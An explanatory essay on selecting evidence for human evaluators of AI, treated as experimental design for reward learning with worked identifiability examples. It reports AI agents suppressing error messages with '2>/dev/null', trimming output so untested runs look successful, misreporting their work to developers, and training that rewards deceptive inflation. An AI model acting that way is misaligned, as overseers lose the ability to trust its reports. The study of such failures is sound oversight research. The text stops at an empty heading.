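# Choosing Which Evidence to Show Human Evaluators of AI

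## Evaluators, evidence and values

The people who judge an AI system's behaviour, called evaluators, rarely see all of it. An overseer, which may be a person or an organisation, decides what to show them, such as a log, a summary, test results, quoted sources, or a simulation of the behaviour's consequences. The overseer collects their judgments partly to check the system and partly to learn what they value, since developers train AI systems to behave in ways that evaluators approve of. The choice of evidence affects both uses. Choosing evidence is much like experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements whose results will tell rival hypotheses apart. Here the hypotheses are the values that an evaluator might hold.

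*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which an AI agent with access to a user's terminal must install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, a toolkit that lets programs run calculations on the card. Even with the drivers in place, the CUDA installation sometimes fails, which normally produces an error message in the log. The agent can prevent this by adding `2>/dev/null` to its command, which makes the operating system discard error messages. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log confirms that the drivers were installed but contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed, and suppressed the message.

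Coding agents do this in ordinary work, and they can do it without intending to deceive. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) gave two Claude models bugs to fix in software projects whose instruction files contained an outdated line. In one project, the line was a test command for a folder that had moved. Claude Haiku 5.5 used the outdated path in 38 of 40 runs, and in 16 of those 38 it hid the resulting message with the same `2>/dev/null`. In every run where an agent tried the command, it also trimmed the output in a way that made the system report success, although no test had run. Nearly all the runs fixed the bug, so an evaluator who saw only the final test results would have found nothing wrong. Agents followed an outdated path in 133 runs across this project and a second one, and mentioned the problem in their final report in only 21 of them.

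Agents can also misread a lack of output. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a run in which a command to change folders failed at step 2 without printing anything. The agent took the empty output for success and built a website in the wrong place, and no sign of trouble appeared until step 23. A person reading the output up to step 22 would have had little more evidence of the failure than the agent did.

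Evaluators also cannot safely rely on the agent's own account of its work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer had to correct or push back against an agent. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. That share grew over time even as such episodes became less frequent overall. The count leaves out misreports that developers didn't notice.

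### Rewards, returns and comparisons

Developers use evaluators' judgments to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for the reward, so developers infer one from people's judgments. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed a person pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which they preferred. The learning system then fitted a reward function to these preferences and trained the agent to score well on it.

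Developers of language models use much the same procedure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence: fine-tune a model on answers written by people, fit a reward model to comparisons between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score highly on the reward model without changing too much. In the paper's running example, two models are asked who the president of South Africa is. One answers Jacob Zuma, but the annotator prefers the other's answer, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change. Comparisons are popular because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. They also don't require people to put a number on their values, which people may be unable to do.

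A reward is the value of a single step or state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole course of behaviour. In the installation example, Lang and colleagues assign a reward of 1 for installing the drivers, 10 for installing CUDA, and −5 for a failed CUDA installation. If the agent hides the failure, it receives a further penalty *r*, which represents how much the evaluator dislikes concealment. Four courses of behaviour matter in this example.

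| What the agent does | What the log contains | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | Drivers confirmed | 1 |
| Installs the drivers and CUDA | Drivers and CUDA confirmed | 11 |
| Installs the drivers, fails at CUDA, leaves the error visible | Drivers confirmed, CUDA error | −4 |
| Installs the drivers, fails at CUDA, hides the error | Drivers confirmed | −4 − *r* |

To get from choices back to returns, the overseer needs a choice model, an assumption about how an evaluator's values produce judgments, mistakes included. In the standard one, the probability of preferring one course of behaviour to another is a logistic function of the difference between their returns:

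P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [G(A) − G(B)]))

G is the return, and β measures how closely the evaluator's choices follow it. At β = 0 the evaluator picks either option with equal probability, and as β grows, they come closer to always picking the one with the higher return.

For example, an evaluator who minds concealment only a little (*r* = 1) might know exactly what happened in two runs. The agent failed at CUDA in both, but it hid the error in the first, for a return of −5, and left it visible in the second, for a return of −4. With β = 0.5, the difference of −1 gives an exponent of 0.5, so the evaluator prefers the hidden failure about 38% of the time. Adding 100 to every return would not change this figure, because the formula uses only the difference.

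Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not choose this way. They treat the model as an optimistic assumption, reasoning that problems that arise even for such an orderly evaluator are likely to be at least as bad in practice.

### Two learning problems

The 38% depends on the evaluator knowing what the agent did. An evaluator who sees only the log must first infer the agent's behaviour from it. The overseer then makes a separate inference, from the evaluator's judgment to the evaluator's values, which requires some idea of what the evaluator thought the agent did.

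A belief model is an assumption about what an evaluator concludes about the full behaviour from the evidence shown. In Lang and colleagues' version, the evaluator assigns a probability to each course of behaviour that could have produced the log, then chooses by expected return. Suppose the evaluator with *r* = 1 sees drivers confirmed and nothing about CUDA, and thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure. The expected return is half of 1 plus half of −5, which is −2. The evaluator then prefers this log to the one with the visible failure, at −4, about 73% of the time. If the agent did hide a failure, the evaluator favours a run they would probably have rejected with full information, and training on such judgments can reward hidden errors.

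Imagine a second evaluator who detests concealment, with *r* = 7, but is more trusting and sees only a 25% chance of a hidden failure. The expected return of the silent log is a quarter of −11 plus three quarters of 1, which is again −2, so this evaluator also prefers the silent log 73% of the time. The two evaluators hold quite different values, but their judgments match exactly. Further comparisons between logs will not help the overseer tell them apart, provided each evaluator is as suspicious of a completely empty log as of one that confirms the drivers, because these judgments depend only on the combination of how much an evaluator dislikes concealment and how strongly they suspect it.

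When both evaluators see the commands that the agent ran, the first still picks the hidden failure over the visible one 38% of the time. For the second, the difference in returns is −7, and the rate at which they pick the hidden failure drops to about 3%.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, argue that an overseer should treat an evaluator's judgment as being about the behaviour the evaluator believes took place. In an early experiment they cite, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved because they thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it. An overseer who takes this as approval of what the hand actually did will teach the robot to hover, whereas one who knows what the evaluators thought they saw can correctly conclude that they like grasping. Lang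 and Forré also doubt that anyone forms probabilities over every possible sequence of events, and instead model beliefs as the degree to which the evaluator thinks certain features are present, such as the correctness of a proof.

Beliefs about the future cause the same trouble, even when nothing in the past is hidden. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid as quickly as possible and compares two clips of it moving. The shorter clip ends at the left edge. Someone who thinks that edge is a dead end may well prefer the longer clip, while someone with the same goal who thinks a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right will prefer the shorter one. An overseer who assumes that the evaluator knows the real layout may conclude from the second person's choice that there is something valuable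 at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring each clip by the rewards within it plus the evaluator's own estimate of what comes next, right or wrong, and inferring both the rewards and the estimate from the evaluator's choices.

### Cases, evidence and questions

An overseer whose evaluators have limited time has to decide which cases to show them, what information to include about each case, and what question to ask.

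Research on learning from human feedback has paid considerable attention to selecting the cases people judge. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes methods that pick the comparison expected to rule out the most hypotheses about the reward. Liu and colleagues explicitly treat case selection as experimental design, and extend it to the selection of annotators, who differ in reliability. But in the standard model they build on, the annotator's choice depends directly on the two answers. The model does not represent evidence about an answer separately, so the question of which evidence to show does not arise.

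Researchers have also varied the question, asking evaluators to rank several options instead of comparing two, or to rate one course of behaviour at a time. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) includes a study with eight participants, who often gave different ratings to runs that the task's built-in reward function scored about the same. Questions can also be about beliefs. Asking "Do you think CUDA installed?" would help the overseer interpret the preference the evaluator gives next, though it reveals little about how much the evaluator minds concealment.

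A selection rule determines which evidence the evaluator sees in each case. For the installation agent, the rule might supply the log, the full list of commands, a report on the state of the machine afterwards, or the result of running a program that needs CUDA. In Lang and Forré's framework, the observations could similarly be partial views of what happened, simulations built to probe a person's opinion of particular situations, or only those cases that the person can judge correctly. Lang and Forré take the set of observations as given and ask what can be learned from it, whereas treating evidence as a design problem means letting that set vary.

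*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) addresses a similar problem for language models that act as judges. It divides the design into which channels of evidence to open, how much of each to supply and in what form, and what requirements the judge's reports must meet. In its experiments, sorting the requirements by type made the judges more precise, but routing the evidence did not. People may not respond in the same way.

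The choice of run and the choice of evidence interact. A run with a hidden failure is well suited to finding out how much someone minds concealment, but only if the overseer shows them more than the log.

### The argument in six premises

An overseer can treat the selection of evidence as experimental design by listing the values an evaluator might hold, predicting what an evaluator with each of those values would say about each possible display of evidence, and showing the evidence for which the predictions differ most usefully. The argument for doing this has six premises.

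1. Judgments depend on evidence that the overseer partly controls. The overseer of the installation agent can hand over the log or the commands. The control is partial because some events leave no record, and some records are too long for anyone to read.

2. Some evidence separates possible values that other evidence leaves confounded. The log draws the same 73% from the two evaluators above, and the commands draw 38% from one and 3% from the other. How far this generalises is a mathematical question about when judgments can pin down values at all.

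3. The overseer can rank evidence in advance. None of the percentages above required asking anybody; they follow from the candidate values and the two models. A design criterion turns such predictions into a single number that ranks possible experiments by how much the overseer expects each to teach.

4. The overseer knows well enough how evaluators interpret the evidence, including what they make of a silence. Suppose the overseer wrongly credits the trusting evaluator with a 50% suspicion of hidden failures. The 73% then implies *r* = 1 when the truth is *r* = 7, and someone who detests concealment goes down as hardly minding it.

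5. Whoever shapes the evidence wants accurate judgments. This has to hold for more than the overseer. The installation agent decides what reaches the log, and its training may depend on the verdict.

6. Showing the evidence reveals the evaluator's values without changing them. A person who reads through a list of suppressed error messages may object strongly to concealment. The premise is that the objection was already there, and that the person would have endorsed it before seeing the list.

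## When judgments can pin down values

The second premise is that some evidence can distinguish values that other evidence cannot. It concerns what an overseer could learn from unlimited judgments. Values are identifiable if unlimited judgments would single them out, apart from differences that never affect what is best to do. If they are not identifiable, more cases of the same kind do not help, and the overseer has to change the evidence.

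How much an overseer needs to know about an evaluator's values depends on the purpose. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a source of data as a function from reward functions to data. If two reward functions produce the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them. This is harmless as long as both lead to the same behaviour. In the installation example, the evaluator who puts the penalty for concealment at *r* = 1 and the one who puts it at *r* = 7 both want the agent to attempt CUDA with errors visible if the attempt succeeds more than a third of the time, and otherwise to stop after the drivers. An overseer who only has to train that agent doesn't need to know the size of the penalty. But if suppressing errors saved the user three points' worth of trouble, the first evaluator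 would accept it and the second would not, so an overseer setting a policy for such cases needs to know which of them is judging.

### Comparisons when evaluators see everything

Suppose an evaluator sees everything that happened in two runs, A and B, and prefers A with probability P. Solving the logistic choice model for the returns gives:

G(A) − G(B) = log(P / (1 − P)) / β

The evaluator with *r* = 1 preferred a hidden failure to a visible one about 38% of the time. With β = 0.5, the formula turns that figure back into a difference of −1, which is the penalty for concealment. An overseer who has such a figure for every pair of runs can set one run's return to zero and calculate the others. The formula gives only differences, so a constant remains unknown, but it never changes which behaviour is best. Under full observation, the judgments therefore determine everything that matters for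 training the agent. This follows from a theorem of Skalse and colleagues.

The rewards of individual states can still be uncertain. If every run visits two states equally often, moving a point of reward from one to the other changes no return. More generally, an overseer could assign a number to each state and add the change in that number to the agent's reward at every step. Ignoring discounting, these additions sum to the last number minus the first, so they shift all returns equally if every run has the same first number and the same last number. Researchers call this potential shaping, and it is why they usually ask whether returns, rather than individual rewards, are identifiable.

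The result depends on the evaluator making mistakes. An evaluator who never made any would always choose the run with the higher return, however small the gap, so the overseer would learn only the order of the returns. When outcomes are uncertain, the order is often not enough to determine what the agent should do. Suppose one evaluator values a successful installation at 11, stopping after the drivers at 1 and a visible failure at −4, while another values them at 2, 1 and −4. Both rank the three outcomes the same way, but the first wants the agent to attempt CUDA if the chance of success is above one third, and the second only if it is above five sixths. Under the logistic model, the overseer can infer the size of the gaps from how often the evaluator makes mistakes.

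Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies heavily on the precise form of the noise and on unlimited data. With many other patterns of error, comparisons would not reveal the size of a difference. The overseer also has to ask the evaluator about the same pair many times to measure a frequency, which is awkward with people because they may remember their earlier answers. The theorem is therefore best read as an upper limit on what the overseer can learn from comparisons.

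In the same paper, Skalse and colleagues show that using two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than using either alone if each can separate some values that the other cannot. But most of the sources they examined leave similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same. They also found that rewards inferred from watching an agent in one environment may not carry over to another. If rewards can depend on where an action leads, the old observations can be compatible with any expected reward wherever an action has different consequences in the new environment. Both results suggest gathering data from more than one environment.

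### Choosing the environment

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied a learner that selects an environment, sees how the agent behaves there, and then selects another.

Amin and Singh separate two reasons why behaviour may fail to reveal a reward function. The first, representational unidentifiability, comes from the way rewards are written down. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to all of them, does not change the best behaviour in any environment, so no experiment could detect it. Experiments also cannot rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, since an indifferent agent might do anything. Amin and Singh regard this kind of unidentifiability as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents.

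Experimental unidentifiability arises when the behaviour seen so far fits two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in other environments. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x, and often passes a square y on the way. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps y is too, but less so. The learner can find out by moving the walls. If x is now 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y and stays there, the learner knows that y has value and something about how that value compares with x's.

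A learner who can build any environment can remove the experimental kind with few experiments. The learner first finds the state with the highest reward by pairing up the states and giving the agent a choice in each pair between staying put and moving to the other. One environment can hold all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The learner finds the state with the lowest reward in the same way. Then, in every remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent takes the gamble, the learner raises α for that state in the next experiment, and if the agent declines, the learner lowers it. This binary search converges on the α at which the agent would be indifferent, which determines where the state's reward lies between the worst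 and the best.

With *d* states and a permitted error of ε, the number of environments grows only in proportion to log(*d*/ε). For 100 states and an error of one hundredth of the range from worst to best, 21 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven for the binary search. This assumes that the learner sees what the agent would do in every state, not just the path it takes.

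Few experimenters can build any environment they like, so Amin and Singh also consider a learner that must choose from a limited set. Each observation rules out the reward functions under which the observed behaviour would not have been optimal. At each step, their greedy method chooses the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the remaining reward functions, whatever the agent does. This works well because an experiment never rules out more after other experiments than it would have before them. If the best possible strategy is guaranteed to rule out a certain volume in *n* experiments, the greedy method gets within ε of that volume in at most *n* × ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper bound on the total volume.

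They tested the method on a simulated 10 × 10 grid, in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The learner could only put up walls. The best of many attempts with a single maze still misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5 points on average. After 25 mazes chosen greedily, the largest error on any square was about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. The greedy method reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

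All of this assumes that the agent behaves optimally. A single mistake in the first stage can permanently eliminate the state that is really best. The greedy method has the same weakness, because it discards every reward function that conflicts with an observation. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) relaxes this assumption. It models the expert's choices as noisy, so an action that conflicts with a reward function makes that function less probable but doesn't rule it out. Its method chooses the environment in which the learner's best current plan is likely to fall furthest short of the ideal. In one of the paper's examples, an expert walks to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. Watching the expert in the same maze forever would reveal only the nearest goal, but three mazes chosen one after another were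 enough to locate all three goals and most of the lava.

An overseer who selects evidence for evaluators resembles the learner with limited options, since only some records exist and only some of those are short enough to read. But the agents in these studies know their mazes, while an evaluator reading a log has to guess part of what happened, and that guess affects the judgment.

### Judgments from part of the record

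Lang and colleagues worked out exactly what an overseer can learn from such an evaluator, assuming the overseer knows the evaluator's beliefs. Their theorem uses two matrices.

The belief matrix **B** has a row for each log the evaluator might see and a column for each course of behaviour. Each row lists the probabilities the evaluator assigns to those courses after reading that log. Multiplying **B** by the list of returns G gives the expected return for each log. When the evaluator with *r* = 1 sees the silent log, the row contains ½ for an agent that stopped and ½ for one that hid a failure, so the expected return is −2, as calculated earlier.

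The matrix **Γ** has a row for each course of behaviour and a column for each state. Each entry counts how often that behaviour visits that state, though later visits may count for less. Multiplying **Γ** by the list of rewards gives the list of returns.

Let G be the evaluator's true returns, and suppose that another list of returns, G*, would lead to exactly the same judgments. The theorem describes how G* can differ from G.

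1. The logistic function never gives the same probability for two different gaps in expected return. If all the judgments agree, then G and G* imply the same gap between any two logs.
2. The expected returns **B**G* and **B**G therefore differ by the same constant *c* for every log.
3. Each row of **B** adds up to 1, so adding *c* to every return adds *c* to every expected return. If D is what remains of the difference between G* and G after subtracting *c*, then **B**D = 0.
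4. Both G and G* are sums of rewards, and so is a constant, because all runs in this model have the same length and the overseer can give every state the same reward. So D must also be a sum of rewards, which means that D = **Γ**R′ for some list of rewards R′.

Conversely, adding any D with these two properties to the true returns leaves all the judgments unchanged. The ambiguity is therefore the set of all such D, which is the intersection of the kernel of **B** with the image of **Γ**, written ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**.

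The kernel of **B** contains the changes in returns that cancel out in the evaluator's expectations for every log. Any other change would affect some judgment. The image of **Γ** contains the changes that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. The overseer can ignore changes outside this image because they are inconsistent with values that add up over states. Returns are identifiable, up to a constant, exactly when zero is the only change in both sets.

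If the evaluator sees everything, each row of **B** has a 1 for the run that actually happened and zeros elsewhere. Its kernel therefore contains only zero, which gives the earlier result for full observation. If each run always produces the same log, but two different runs share a log, then **B** has fewer rows than columns, so its kernel must contain a nonzero vector. Whether this does any harm depends on **Γ**.

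### An example with three end states

Suppose an agent's work can end in three ways: the software is installed openly, it is installed with error messages suppressed, or it is not installed. The log shows only whether the software is there. An evaluator who sees that it is installed thinks the two ways of installing it equally likely. The belief matrix is then:

| | Installed openly | Installed, errors suppressed | Not installed |
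|---|---|---|---|
| Log shows software | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Log shows no software | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Consider three evaluators who share these beliefs but have different values. In the order of the columns, their returns are (2, 2, 0), (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). The first doesn't care how the agent installs the software, the second sees no value in an installation with suppressed errors, and the third sees value only in that. All three assign an expected return of 2 to the log that shows the installed software and 0 to the other log. With β = 0.5, each of them prefers the first log 73% of the time. The overseer therefore can't learn which evaluator is answering, however many more questions it asks about these logs.

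In terms of the theorem, the kernel of **B** consists of all multiples of (1, −1, 0), because a gain for one kind of installation is offset by an equal loss for the other. Each course of behaviour here is a single end state, so its return is the reward of that state and **Γ** is the identity matrix. Every change in returns is therefore possible, and the whole kernel counts as ambiguity. Adding 2 × (1, −1, 0) to the first evaluator's returns gives the second's, and subtracting it instead gives the third's.

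Training an agent on the wrong values can do unlimited harm, even when those values fit the evaluator's judgments. If an overseer trains the agent on (0, 4, 0) when the truth is (4, 0, 0), the agent suppresses errors and earns a return of 0 when it could have earned 4. The values (1002, −998, 0) also fit the same judgments, and an evaluator who holds them loses 2,000 points from the same mistake. Lang and colleagues give a general version of the example, in which the evaluator's beliefs and values can be anything. However bad one of the two look-alike states really is, some set of values that fits the judgments ranks it above everything else.

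One extra entry in the log is enough to remove the ambiguity. If the log also records whether the agent suppressed errors, then each end state has a log of its own and **B** becomes the identity matrix. The three evaluators now respond differently:

| Returns | Prefers software to no software, original log | Prefers open to suppressed installation, extended log |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | 73% | 50% |
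| (4, 0, 0) | 73% | 88% |
| (0, 4, 0) | 73% | 12% |

The overseer can tell the evaluators apart even if the extra entry is only a clue to what happened, such as an unusually short log file. If evaluators who see a reassuring clue think it 80% likely that the agent installed the software openly, the expected return rises from 2 to 3.2 for the evaluator with returns (4, 0, 0), falls to 0.8 for (0, 4, 0) and stays at 2 for (2, 2, 0). These three evaluators would choose a log with the clue over one without it 65%, 35% and 50% of the time, respectively.

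Lang and Forré prove a general theorem of this kind for their feature-based belief model, assuming that the evaluator values each feature separately. The ambiguity disappears if weighted sums of the evaluator's beliefs about the observations can reproduce every combination of features that can really occur. This condition is also necessary unless the overseer can rule out some values beforehand.

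The theorem implies that the revealing evidence can come from a different case. In the example, the features are "software installed" and "errors suppressed". The original log conveys the belief (1, ½), which is not a multiple of (1, 0), the vector for an open installation. If the overseer adds a case in which the agent plainly suppressed errors and installed nothing, that case conveys (0, 1). Subtracting half of (0, 1) from (1, ½) gives (1, 0), so the overseer can work out what an open installation is worth. An evaluator with returns (4, 0, 0) would prefer the new case to an ordinary failure to install only 12% of the time, compared with 88% for the one with (0, 4, 0). Adding such a case could help when the commands from the original runs are lost or too long to read. The method works only if people dislike suppression equally in both settings, which is a substantial assumption about how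 their values are structured.

Assumptions can also replace evidence. If an overseer assumes that nobody cares about suppressed errors, (2, 2, 0) is the only candidate left. In Lang and Forré's framework, restricting the values in advance reduces the ambiguity in this way, but if the restriction is wrong, the overseer could not tell from the judgments in this example.

For an evaluator's judgments to determine the returns, the beliefs that different displays produce must be linearly independent, not just different. Lang and colleagues describe three states that each produce a different random mixture of three observations. Someone who could repeat the observation endlessly would eventually know which state they were looking at. But one mixture is exactly the average of the other two, so the evaluator's judgments still leave the returns ambiguous.

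### Help from the structure of the task

In the example with three end states, **Γ** did not help because each state appeared in only one run. When runs share states, judgments about one run can provide information about another.

The length of time an agent is out of view can help an evaluator infer which hidden state it was in. Lang and colleagues describe an environment with one visible state and two hidden states that look alike to the evaluator. The agent starts in the visible state, enters one of the hidden states and returns. It tends to stay longer in one hidden state than in the other. An evaluator who knows how the agent behaves might conclude from a one-step absence that the second hidden state is 80% likely, and from a two-step absence that both are equally likely. Changing the first hidden state's reward by *x* and the second's by *y* would leave the evaluator's judgments unchanged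 only if 0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0 and *x* + *y* = 0, which means both must be zero. The judgments therefore identify the rewards of both hidden states, even though the evaluator can never directly distinguish them.

In a similar installation task from the same paper, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation prints nothing by default, so a log that shows only Python could mean that NumPy was installed successfully or that the agent never tried to install it. The agent can also use a verbose setting, which proves that the installation worked but produces long output that the evaluator would prefer not to see.

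The overseer can work out the value of stopping after Python from three other logs, all of them unambiguous. Doing nothing has a return of 0, and a failed attempt at NumPy without Python has a return of −1, so a failure lowers the return by 1. Installing Python and then failing at NumPy has a return of 0, so Python on its own must be worth 1. If the evaluator is 90% confident that silence means success and values the silent log at 5.5, the overseer can solve 0.9*x* + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 and find that a quiet success is worth 6.

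The original task, with the Nvidia drivers and CUDA, has no such remedy. The agent can install CUDA successfully with or without error suppression, and the log shows the same success message either way. Neither kind of success occurs in any other run, so we can learn from the judgments only the average of their two values, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs.

### Four simulated cases

Lang and colleagues tested these predictions in four simulated cases, two for each task. A simulated evaluator compared every pair of runs, and the learning system received the exact probability of each choice. One version of the system fitted rewards as if the evaluator saw everything. The other used the evaluator's belief matrix to fit them. Each version then calculated the best behaviour under its learned rewards. The researchers ran every case ten times and got the same behaviour each time.

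| Task and settings | Truly best behaviour | Learned when assuming full view | Learned when modelling partial view |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA: 50% chance of success, evaluator 50% suspicious of silence | Attempt, errors visible | Attempt, errors hidden | Attempt, errors hidden |
| CUDA: 10% chance of success, evaluator 90% suspicious of silence | Stop after drivers | Attempt, errors visible | Stop after drivers |
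| NumPy: 50% chance of success, evaluator 90% sure that silence means success | Install quietly | Stop after Python | Install quietly |
| NumPy: 50% chance of success, evaluator 10% sure that silence means success | Install quietly | Install verbosely | Install quietly |

The system that assumed a full view went wrong in all four cases. In the first, it learned deceptive inflation, which means earning approval by looking better than it was. In the second and fourth, it accepted a worse result to avoid looking worse than it was. Modelling the partial view led to the best behaviour in three cases. Both NumPy results match the theorem's prediction, since no ambiguity remains in that task.

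In the first case, the system had the right beliefs and perfect data and still failed. With the true rewards, the expected return is 3.5 for attempting CUDA openly and 3 for attempting it with errors hidden. But the judgments don't determine how much of the value of success belongs to each method. If the evaluator thinks both methods are equally likely when the log confirms CUDA, moving a little over half a point from open success to success with errors hidden leaves every judgment unchanged but makes hiding errors look better. Many reward functions fit the judgments, and the system settled on one that favoured hiding errors.

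The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck, which a calculation supports. Stopping after installing the drivers is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5, so an evaluator who sees a silent log and thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely expects a return of −4.4. The expected return would be the same if stopping were worth −3.5 and a hidden failure −4.5. With matching changes to the runs that never installed the drivers, all the other judgments would also stay the same. But under these values the agent should attempt CUDA openly, for an expected return of −2.5, instead of stopping. The system could have learned these incorrect values from the same data.

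Modelling an evaluator's beliefs can even produce worse results than ignoring them. Suppose two end states produce the same log and are both worth 0, while a third produces a different log and is worth 1. A system that assumes the evaluator sees everything learns these values correctly and picks the third state. A system that correctly models the evaluator as considering the first two equally likely could instead learn values of 5, −5 and 1, which fit the judgments just as well because the first two still average 0. It would then pick the first state. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learning methods that act cautiously when several sets of values fit the judgments.

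These simulations are small, and the system was given the evaluator's beliefs, which no overseer of real people can expect. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in these beliefs lead to only small errors in the returns, but only where the correct beliefs would leave no ambiguity. The CUDA task doesn't meet this condition when the evaluator has the original log, but the overseer can change that by adding the agent's commands. Each of the eight possible runs then has its own log, and comparisons between them determine all the returns up to a constant.

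## Predicting how much a judgment will teach

Values are identifiable if unlimited judgments would be enough to determine them. In the example with three end states, the overseer could tell the evaluators apart by recording in the log whether the agent suppressed errors, or by including only a clue about whether it did. An overseer who can collect only fifty judgments also needs to know which option would require fewer. The third premise is that the overseer can calculate this before asking any evaluator.

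### Expected information gain

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed rating an experiment by how much it should reduce the experimenter's uncertainty. He measured uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from communication theory. If an evaluator approves with probability *p*, the entropy of the answer in bits is:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when *p* is one half and zero when the answer is certain. The expected information gain is a difference between two entropies:

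Gain = H(answer) − average over possible values of H(answer, given those values)

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses this formula to choose which comparison to show an evaluator. The first term is the overseer's uncertainty about the evaluator's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the overseer knew the evaluator's values, since a person doesn't always answer the same comparison the same way. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing those values.

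Suppose an overseer considers two hypotheses about an evaluator's values equally likely, and a piece of evidence would win approval 80% of the time under the first and 20% under the second. The overall chance of approval is 50%, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Given either hypothesis, the entropy is 0.72 bits, so the overseer can expect to gain about 0.28 bits of information about which hypothesis is true. If the chance of approval were 50% under both hypotheses, the overseer would be just as unsure of the answer but would gain no information from it about which is true.

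A single judgment can yield at most 1 bit, so a gain of 0.28 bits is respectable. Each approval multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by four, and each rejection divides them by four. An overseer will need between six and seven judgments on average to be at least 99% sure which hypothesis is true.

An overseer who looks for uncertain answers can choose the wrong evidence, as the installation example shows. Both evaluators answer 73% when they see only the log, but they answer 38% and 3% when they see the commands. The answer based on the log has higher entropy, at 0.84 bits against 0.73. But it gives no information about which evaluator is answering, while the answer based on the commands gives about 0.16 bits.

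In the example with three end states, the overseer learns much faster from one way of extending the log than from the other. If the three evaluators are equally likely, asking them to compare an open installation with a suppressed one yields about 0.32 bits when the log records suppression. Asking them to compare a log that has the reassuring clue with one that lacks it yields about 0.04 bits, so the overseer would need several times as many judgments to learn the same amount.

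Real overseers have far more than two or three hypotheses. In Zhou and Biyik's method, each hypothesis is a setting of a neural network, so the method samples networks that fit the answers so far and averages over them. A simpler, popular alternative picks the comparison for which the sampled networks' predictions of the person's choice differ most.

Information gain treats all differences between hypotheses as equally worth knowing. The evaluators with *r* = 1 and *r* = 7 want the same behaviour from the installation agent, so an overseer who only has to train that agent has no use for the 0.16 bits. Such an overseer can group the hypotheses by the behaviour each one implies and calculate the information gain about the group instead. The calculation also covers only the listed hypotheses. If the evaluator's real concern is not among them, a display that would have revealed it can still score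 zero.

### When one display is better for every purpose

Sometimes the overseer can rank two displays without settling on prior probabilities or a purpose. The mathematician David Blackwell worked out the conditions in the early 1950s. Display A is at least as informative as display B if the overseer could produce B's answers by adding noise to A's:

P_B(*y* | values) = Σₓ M(*y* | *x*) × P_A(*x* | values)

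Here M(*y* | *x*) is the probability of turning answer *x* into answer *y*, and it must not depend on the evaluator's values. Blackwell proved that A meets this condition exactly when it is at least as useful as B for every decision the overseer might face, whatever the stakes and prior probabilities.

The extended log and the clue satisfy the condition. If the overseer reversed a random 30.9% of the answers given with the extended log, the three evaluators' rates of 50%, 88% and 12% would become 50%, 65% and 35%, the rates for the clue. So when the two cost the same, the overseer should always choose the extended log.

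Most pairs of displays have no such ranking. Suppose that display A wins approval 90% of the time under the first hypothesis and 50% under the second, while display B wins approval 50% of the time under the first and 10% under the second. If the hypotheses are equally likely, a judgment on either display yields about 0.15 bits of information about which is true. With display A, a rejection favours the second hypothesis by five to one, but an approval favours the first by less than two to one. With display B, an approval favours the first hypothesis by five to one, but a rejection favours the second by less than two to one. An overseer who will relax a rule only on strong evidence for the first hypothesis therefore needs display B.

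Showing an evaluator more evidence can teach the overseer less about values, because the overseer learns about values only from the judgment, and a better-informed evaluator can give a less revealing one. Blackwell's theorem therefore doesn't show that evaluators should always see everything. It implies that more evidence never leaves an ideal evaluator worse informed about what the agent did, since they can ignore whatever is irrelevant. Real people sometimes judge worse with more information.

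### Fisher information and the determinant

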